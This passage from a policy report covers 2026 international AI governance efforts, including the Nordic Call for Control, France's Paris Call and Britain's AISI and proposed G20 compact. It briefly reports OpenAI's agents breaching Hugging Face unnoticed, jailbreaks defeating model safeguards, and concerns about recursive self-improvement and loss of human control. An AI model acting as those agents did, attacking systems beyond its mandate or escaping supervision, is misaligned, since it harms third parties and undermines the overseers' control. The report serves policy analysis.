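The United States objected to the whole idea. Two days before the launch, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). On 22 September he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was also not keen on working closely with China. After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping that week, he agreed to a hotline for high-risk incidents, but The Irish Times' *Are global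 controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes him explaining that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

China did not sign either, although it accepts the principle of international oversight within the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" to be formed soon. Beijing may dislike a text written by mostly Western leaders, and it may not want outside evaluators inside Chinese labs.

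Japan, South Korea and India were missing too, and none of them seems to have explained why. Japan came closest on 9 November, when its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). All three countries belong to Pax Silica, as does Britain, but so do Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call. Membership alone therefore does not show that the three stayed out to avoid annoying Washington.

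### Singapore

Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or Southeast Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the decision in a Facebook post on 22 September. The Straits Times reported that he wanted the country to benefit from AI but said the technology's dangers crossed national borders, so governments would have to cooperate on safeguards. He also said the supporters still had to find practical ways to bring in more countries.

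At home, Singapore has relied on voluntary testing. In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a set of tests and software that companies can choose to run on their own systems. Google, Microsoft and IBM were founding members of the foundation that took it over a year later. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator recruited testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in models from Anthropic, Meta and others. OpenAI opened an office in the city at about the same time. Good relations with the labs have given Singapore a larger role in testing than most countries of six million people have.

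Wong signed a demand for mandatory testing that Singapore had not imposed on anyone. This makes sense for a small market. If Singapore alone required tests, a lab could delay its release there at little cost, and the city would lose the product and the lab's goodwill. If many countries imposed the same requirement, Singapore would get the protection without those losses.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly on 27 September and raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and negotiate the binding details later. That makes it easier to join, but the process can be very slow. The climate convention dates from 1992, and its first protocol with binding emissions targets came into force in 2005.

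### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated almost exactly its wording on a new institution. Five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that he also welcomed a brief on the loss of human control, written by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel is one of the "existing international mechanisms" on which the new institution could build. However, Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the sponsors will need to win over his successor.

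Two days after the launch, France convened the Security Council to discuss AI. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems so that states could check whether others were keeping their promises, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to report incidents that affect global security. His proposals overlap heavily with the Call, but he began with something the United States and China might both accept. He also said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

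Altman told the council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more sceptical, although OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He also criticised "fear-based narratives". During the attack, Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Mandatory tests that reward models for refusing all hacking requests would therefore also penalise the tools that defenders need.

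The governments disagreed on how to respond. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, replied, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He thought countries should build their own expertise and share good practice. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council cannot impose rules that either opposes.

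### Objections to the Call

Some critics thought the Call misidentified the problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global treaty would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' recklessness. He is right that a treaty would take years, but his remedy depends on American prosecutors as much as the Call depends on American diplomats. It also offers little to Kenya or Singapore, which have far less power over the companies.

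Many analysts expect a global standards body to have little effect unless Washington and Beijing support it, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's story. The article adds that the governments pushing hardest mostly buy AI and do not host the leading labs. The IAEA's history supports the analysts' view, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both members from its first year. Washington could also obstruct outside testing directly. An order like the one of 12 June, which barred every foreign national from two models, would presumably bar foreign evaluators too.

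Buyers have some power, though. If all the signatories required the same independent test before buying, a lab would have to pass it or stop selling to Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and the rest. The signatories have not promised to do this. Nicolas Moës, head of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, agreed that no government could manage alone but said that statements would need diplomatic, political and financial capital behind them, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*.

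The sponsors argue that somebody has to begin. Støre told the Journal that he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered, and that other leaders were stepping forward to see where they could take responsibility. After the October meeting, he said there was a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings. Experts from interested countries are due to study ways of making AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Finland and Norway have also reached the companies through the Paris Call, which they signed on 9 November with four other states and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

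## France: international rules, national investment and the Paris Call

A year before the Paris Call, Macron was urging Europeans above all to use more AI. On 25 November 2025 he told investors and technology executives at AdoptAI, a conference in Paris, that France and Europe needed a "massive acceleration" in adoption. He wanted every large company and most smaller ones to be using AI by 2030, according to Anadolu Agency's *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe* (2025). He promised 300 "AI ambassadors" to help businesses, and training for 50,000 public officials. He also proposed simpler regulation, more investment and stronger protection against American and Chinese technology giants for Europe.

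Safety was already part of French policy. Macron had asked for a "framework of trust" at the Paris summit in February 2025, and France's priorities for its 2026 G7 presidency included an international consensus on AI safety. But the risk he stressed at AdoptAI was that Europe would fall behind.

### Macron's proposal for an international organisation

By September 2026 Macron was stressing other risks. On Saint-Pierre and Miquelon he stood beside Carney, who named the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront of AI. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reported that Carney said the four had to "join forces" on regulation. Later that month, while receiving Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée Palace, Macron called for an international organisation for AI. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which drew on a French agency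 report, he said that the best models must not end up with a few people who would decide for all humanity, or lead to a loss of control.

Those two dangers call for different institutions. If too few people hold the best models, an organisation could share access to them or help more countries develop their own. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, had promoted a plan on its website to help more countries build models (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and researchers from six European institutions were among those proposing that countries pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. If the danger is loss of control, though, putting powerful models in more hands gives more people the chance to make a mistake, so an organisation would have to inspect models and sometimes restrict them.

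The proposal won unexpected support from Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the far-left party La France Insoumise. He said Macron had made the right choice and pointed out that the Pope, China and some twenty other states wanted something similar. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, suggested regular meetings of experts and heads of state, modelled on the UN's climate panel and climate conferences. He also wanted a French public body, like the medicines agency, to test AI systems before they go on sale. A medicines agency can refuse a product, so Faure's version would go well beyond what Macron obtained in November. Mélenchon and Faure are both running in the 2027 presidential election, in which Macron cannot stand because he has served two consecutive terms.

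### The meeting of 9 November 2026

Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, on the opening day of the 2026 Paris Peace Forum. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did officials from the UN and the OECD. Executives of seven companies joined them, including Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Bengio also attended.

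Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was the most surprising participant, given Trump's opposition to international control of AI. The US government seems to have wanted to take part in the discussion without having to accept the result.

Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part in the meeting but did not sign the resulting declaration, so Macron overstated the outcome when he wrote on X afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone" (translated by NDTV, 2026).

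### Who signed

The six states that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), relying on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists four other organisations: LawZero (founded by Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign-policy institute). Some Canadian coverage included Japan among the governments, but the Canadian government's list does not. The text remains open to others.

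Every government that signed the Paris Call, except France's, had already signed the Nordic Call for Control in September. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission had backed the Nordic statement but did not sign the Paris one. France also brought in the companies, none of which had signed in September.

Six of the ten companies that signed, including Mistral and Synthesia, were the smaller firms that had represented G7 countries at Evian. Four of the six come from Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, whose governments did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only signatories with models at the very front of the field, unless one counts Microsoft, which is better known for selling other labs' models than its own.

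Google, Meta, China and Chinese labs did not join the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Meta are unlikely to object to voluntary commitments as such, since both had signed Trump's accord at the White House six weeks earlier. Their absence matters more than that of most governments, because a common system of testing and warnings would not cover Google's Gemini models, which have more than a billion users.

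### What the signatories promised

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by reaffirming an interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". It lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and the Nordic statement as groundwork. The signatories make three commitments.

Policymakers, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They intend to build on the work of NAAIMES, an international network of public testing bodies that includes Britain's AISI. Evaluators would examine loss of human control over a system and malicious use, above all in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository.

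The standard format may be the most useful part of the plan. Each lab now chooses its own tests and reports the results in its own way, so a ministry cannot easily tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. Much will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. Some would help an attacker, but a lab could also call a result sensitive to hide an embarrassing score.

Another difficulty is that researchers want deep access to models so they can test them rigorously, while companies say too much openness would expose weaknesses or confidential data. For now, developers keep practical control of the checks, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. The Nordic statement had demanded mandatory testing before release, but in Paris the developers promised only to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models.

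Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, strengthen internal oversight, and set up ways to interrupt a model, such as by restricting, pausing or shutting it down. Diario Huarpe pointed out that the text creates no international authority that could order them to do so, and stopping a system that runs on many servers at once is technically hard.

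Mistral cannot switch off an open model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, often through Hugging Face, another signatory, so safeguards for such models have to be in place before release.

The governments of France, Finland and the Netherlands also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. The EU had a draft directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was dropping the proposal.

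The signatories will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. Governments plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The EU's AI Office opened such a channel in November 2025.

Diario Huarpe compares the reporting scheme to an aircraft's black box because it would record an agent's instructions, the tools it used and the decisions it took, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. In July, a shared channel might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agent had attacked it. But OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening, so it could not have sent an early warning.

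The governments and companies will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. This is what remained of the international organisation that Macron had asked for in September. The mechanism would resemble the platform he announced at Evian and the high-level group that the G7 digital ministers discussed in October, neither of which exists yet.

### Criticism of the Paris Call

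The sharpest criticism in France came from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety organisation that had helped write the pooling plan of November 2025. It thinks the Call is weak because the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. Under the Call, a regulator might one day learn from the public repository that one model gives more help with a biological weapon than another, but nobody has agreed at what point either model is too dangerous to release.

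CeSIA had already made the underlying argument about the EU's AI Act in *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts"), which complained that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs certification by an independent body before being sold in Europe, whereas a frontier model does not. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do so themselves, against thresholds of acceptable risk they have set. The 2024 Seoul commitments, on which the Paris Call builds, have the same weakness. CeSIA would prefer an AI equivalent of the IAEA that sets common red lines and checks that states and companies respect them. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* predicts that signatories will abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

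France's decision to start with common tests is defensible. Governments will struggle to agree on a limit while every lab measures danger differently, so the tests probably have to come first. SaferAI, a France-based critic of the labs' safety practices, signed the Call. But the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable, so it will be difficult to tell whether common tests are a first step or the final result.

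Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was more concerned about enforcement. He did not object to the declaration's contents but said they would not work without regulators to follow up. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* he suggested asking the families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, how well the industry's voluntary standards work. After a mass shooting there in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without alerting the police. The case is directly relevant to the third commitment because OpenAI had the information and decided by its own standard that it did not need to pass it on.

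The French presidency argues that the Call brings together, for the first time, commitments by AI companies to an international response. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so the Call is new in a narrower sense: governments and companies signed the same text and each took on tasks. A company that breaks its promises now breaks them to six governments, one of which is a large customer of the industry and investor in it.

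### Mistral, data centres and the December pact

The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, and the armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use the company's models. At AdoptAI in 2025, Macron announced a letter of intent between France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP to coordinate Europe's industrial AI efforts.

Electricity is the main thing France can offer the rest of the industry. Its nuclear plants produce a large surplus of low-carbon power, and the government has designated sites where developers can build data centres. The Dunkirk site Macron announced in 2025 would provide more than 700 megawatts, nearly as much as all the data centres France had at the time. According to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), Macron wrote on 1 December 2026 that projects had reserved 25 gigawatts, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the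 end of 2025.

Developers often reserve more grid capacity than they end up using, so the 25 gigawatts reserved may overstate what these projects will need. Twenty-five gigawatts is about two-fifths of the capacity of the French nuclear fleet. France's net electricity exports averaged about 10 gigawatts in 2024, a record year, so its present surplus could not supply all these projects.

Building data centres in France would not by itself make the country independent. Much of the €109 billion in AI investment that Macron announced in February 2025 came from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield. Even Alice Recoque, the publicly funded supercomputer that Macron presented as a way to compete with the world's technological powers, will use processors from AMD, an American company whose exports the US government can restrict.

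Most recently, on 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted European leaders and eight companies in Paris: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The companies committed to working together on AI projects. Macron had written the day before, "We do not want simply to be the consumers of others' innovations." He described a growth pact in which firms invest and form more partnerships in Europe while governments create the conditions for them to expand. Its instruments would include a European sovereign fund.

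The French presidency said the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035, a little under 1% of the EU's annual output. This is an estimate of economic benefits, not of how much the companies will spend. Mistral is the only one of the eight companies known as an AI lab, and the others could become the large industrial customers it needs close to home. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, also stands to gain from Mistral's success because it invested €1.3 billion in the company in 2025.

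### Rules and national champions

Macron argues that the two goals support each other rather than conflict. In the same post of 1 December, he said he was convinced that Europe must use its savings to finance its own innovation and that people will not adopt AI on a large scale without trust. The French public seems to need persuading. One CeSIA article is titled *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to speed up AI").

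France's record on binding law is more mixed. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting mandatory duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act, while Mistral was lobbying against them, and Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral were among dozens of executives who asked the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years. France then supported the EU's "digital omnibus", a package that postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems by nearly two years, as CeSIA noted.

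France can support both the omnibus and the Paris Call without strict inconsistency. High-risk systems under the Act are tools such as software that sorts job applications, many of which the companies in the December pact build and use, while the Paris Call deals with frontier models. But the combination is convenient for France, which has sought relief from binding rules that its own industry would have to follow, while its international safety commitments are not binding and weigh most heavily on two American labs.

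So far the two goals conflict very little, largely because the Call requires so little of French companies. That would change if governments adopted the shared limits CeSIA wants and Mistral came close enough to the frontier to reach them. Mistral attracts many customers because they can download some of its models and run them without asking permission. A binding duty to be able to interrupt a dangerous model would be hard to reconcile with that business, and the French government, as a shareholder, would have a financial reason to oppose it.

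## The United Kingdom: human control as a G20 goal, without a national AI law

France has backed a lab of its own, while Britain's main asset in dealing with the labs is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, sometimes before their public release. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI has expertise but no legal powers, so it depends on the labs' goodwill. The governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the labs by law but has not yet done so.

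### What Burnham inherited from Starmer

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Andy Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026.

Ministers had a fairly narrow bill in mind. In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments evaluate their frontier models before release, and the bill would have made this a legal duty. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. Three months later, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Chi Onwurah, the Labour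 chair of the Commons technology committee, had asked the science minister whether American criticism explained the delay. In December, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" and noted that there was still no bill.

Growth was one of those priorities. Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 focused on innovation and made little mention of safety. Microsoft estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion, though Microsoft sells the technology.

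Hansen takes a harsher view in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Chartist. The essay argues that Starmer dropped the manifesto promise for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" bill, and that American technology companies may have captured British policy. Its evidence is mainly the Tech Prosperity Deal that Starmer signed with Trump and the contracts that Palantir, an American data company, won soon afterwards. That shows a close relationship, but not that any frontier lab decided what went into British law.

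In February 2025 Kyle also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, in a speech that rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he explained that the institute's scientists worked on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and that they did not study freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI.

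Critics thought more than the institute's name had changed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory as a sign that the government wanted frontier AI for military use. But in his Munich speech Kyle still listed loss of control among the UK institute's subjects, and he wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The new name, announced three days after Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, probably mattered most as a signal to Washington.

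### Testing by agreement

AISI has produced useful results without any legal powers. In early 2024 it tested a frontier model before release for the first time. That April it reported that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards of the publicly available models it had tested. Two years later it was among the few public bodies outside the United States that could evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it found substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, ministers cited that finding in a warning to company bosses, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. Most of Britain's allies had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the model.

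A lab can end this arrangement whenever it wants. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, and Burnham replied in general terms about AI's risks and benefits. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release. The test shows that OpenAI was cooperating, but not whether Anthropic was.

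The institute is in a stronger position with open models because it needs nobody's consent to examine a model with published weights. Kyle said in a statement to Parliament that it would test models wherever they came from, "open or closed".

 

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July made AISI's dependence on the labs harder to defend. A letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether they were considering legal requirements. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that by the UN General Assembly in September, officials had told the labs that Britain expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate if the labs did not provide it.

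### The last weekend of November

AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table in September. He turned his own attention to AI only after an attack in the last week of November forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline.

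On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. Downing Street did not publish their answers. Burnham planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.

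The next day AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published on the Monday at his request. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) focused mainly on the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Labs already use their models to help develop the next ones, and the directors thought full automation had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain", but they believed that if nothing changed, AI could develop faster than people's ability to supervise it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that existing safety techniques had serious limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would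 be adequate for much more capable systems.

AISI's measurements support part of this. Its researchers track the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures show fast progress in one skill, but not when a model will be able to design its successor, which is presumably one reason for the directors' uncertainty.

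Burnham read the letter's main conclusion, including the caveat, to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. The committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. He told members that the world was at a "tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm, but that it was "not all doom".

He also told them that the pensions ministry's attackers had used AI, which officials inferred from the attack's speed and nature. Nobody had yet established who was responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though Burnham gave no breakdown, as International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted. These attacks are evidence of people misusing AI, but they provide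 little evidence about whether people are losing control of it, which was the subject of the letter.

The domestic measures Burnham announced deal mostly with the attacks. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had set aside £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require providers of essential services, data centres and IT contractors to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill puts no duties on the labs whose models the attackers may be using. It also doesn't yet cover government services such as the pensions ministry, although ministers have promised to review this.

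### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety, built on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
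- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI works for the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first is a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If AISI's directors are right about current safety techniques, a lab could sign up to it in good faith and still fail. The second and third are closer to rules that a government could write and enforce, though they are milder than the Call for Control, which demands mandatory testing. Burnham's version would have independent experts check developers' work, but it leaves open whether a developer could refuse them and what would happen to a model they thought unsafe.

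Burnham is due to present his ideas at the G20 leaders' summit that Trump hosts in Miami this December. AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards beforehand, for the governments to discuss. Britain then has about a year to negotiate before the leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. At the rate AISI measured in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double at least twice before the Manchester summit.

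He is also offering other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of AISI to help make frontier models safe. The institute had already deepened its partnership with Australia's AI safety institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June, according to its website. The offer could be the most useful part of the plan for governments without their own testers, because it doesn't have to wait for a treaty. But AISI can share its methods and staff more easily than its access to unreleased models. Labs give British officials that access on agreed terms, and they may not want the results to reach every government that AISI works with.

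Trump is the largest obstacle to a G20 compact. He has written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 normally works by consensus, though its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 despite an American boycott. A compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over the leading labs. Burnham has therefore tried to reassure Trump. Before their first meeting, in September, he said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and having no more safeguards, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

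### Three statements that Britain did not sign

Britain has repeatedly joined discussions of joint texts and then not signed them. The first case was the Paris summit of February 2025. Starmer did not attend, and his officials thought the final statement did not address security enough.

That objection can't explain why Burnham stayed out of the Call for Control, which is about little else. He told the General Assembly in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", which would bring in initiatives such as Norway's. Darren Jones, a minister under Starmer, offered another explanation on X. He wrote that Britain would want to stay "in lock step with the United States" partly because it has special access to American models through AISI. Jones thought Britain should sign anyway and then negotiate with Washington over how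 to apply the text. He expected room for an agreement on mandatory testing because the two countries already led the world in voluntary testing.

In November Burnham joined Macron's meeting on the Paris Call but did not sign the text. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that he thanked Macron, offered AISI's expertise and described his plans for the G20.

Jones's explanation works less well here. The American treasury secretary took part in the same meeting, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so a British signature would hardly have provoked Washington. It seems more likely that Burnham was saving his commitments for Manchester. Both motives were probably real, and concern about Washington's reaction was probably stronger in September, when he was about to meet Trump for the first time. Britain did sign the Pax Silica declaration six days after the Paris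 meeting.

The three texts Britain did not sign are not binding, so signing them would have created no legal duty. But not signing weakens Britain's claim to be a broker, since governments that signed the Nordic and French texts may wonder why they should now sign the British one.

### The King's principles

The labs supported one text that came out of Britain in 2026, but the government did not write it. On 17 September King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. Hassabis, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Anthropic's head of global affairs attended, as did Narayan for the government. The King called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether people did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to the Associated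 Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026).

The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks among the participants. The King launched the resulting Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Burnham attended, along with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

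The ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and "prudence at the frontier" as common sense. AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and widen opportunities in work and education. HeadTopics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) reported that the principles also call for AI's benefits and burdens to be shared fairly and for humans to remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The most concrete line, which The National quoted, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". To apply it, a court would need to know what is proportionate and what a lab ought to have foreseen.

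The King cannot make a law, fine a company or order a test, and by convention he acts on the advice of ministers. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the foundation said the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. The King can, however, bring people together. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering would not have been possible without him, and Google and Nvidia did back the principles after staying out of the Paris Call.

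That may be because it asks less of them. The Paris signatories took on tasks that outsiders can check, such as building a common framework for evaluations. Any lab could probably claim to meet the King's principles already. Hassabis valued them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values and people's relationship with technology. George Osborne, a former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said safety should set "the pace of progress".

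### The dispute over a British AI bill

Three days before the Dumfries House meeting, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, had asked for a much firmer step, a comprehensive AI bill. It argued that existing British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so the law falls on the employer or hospital using the system and hardly at all on the company that designed it. No regulator can test a model before release or stop a dangerous one, and AISI relies on cooperation, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

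Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* sets out the proposals in more detail. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would be established in law. A single new regulator could block a system or order it off the market. High-risk uses would need approval in advance. Companies would have to tell people when AI significantly affects a decision about them. The committee also wanted to ban some things outright, including developing AI powerful enough to escape human control.

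Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had already introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of causing serious damage to Britain's security. That definition may be too broad, since a model that is only very good at hacking could meet it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of passing, because the government did not support it and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

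The government's 14 November deadline to answer the committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Burnham's announcement of 30 November contained a compact, a committee and a cyber bill, but no AI bill.

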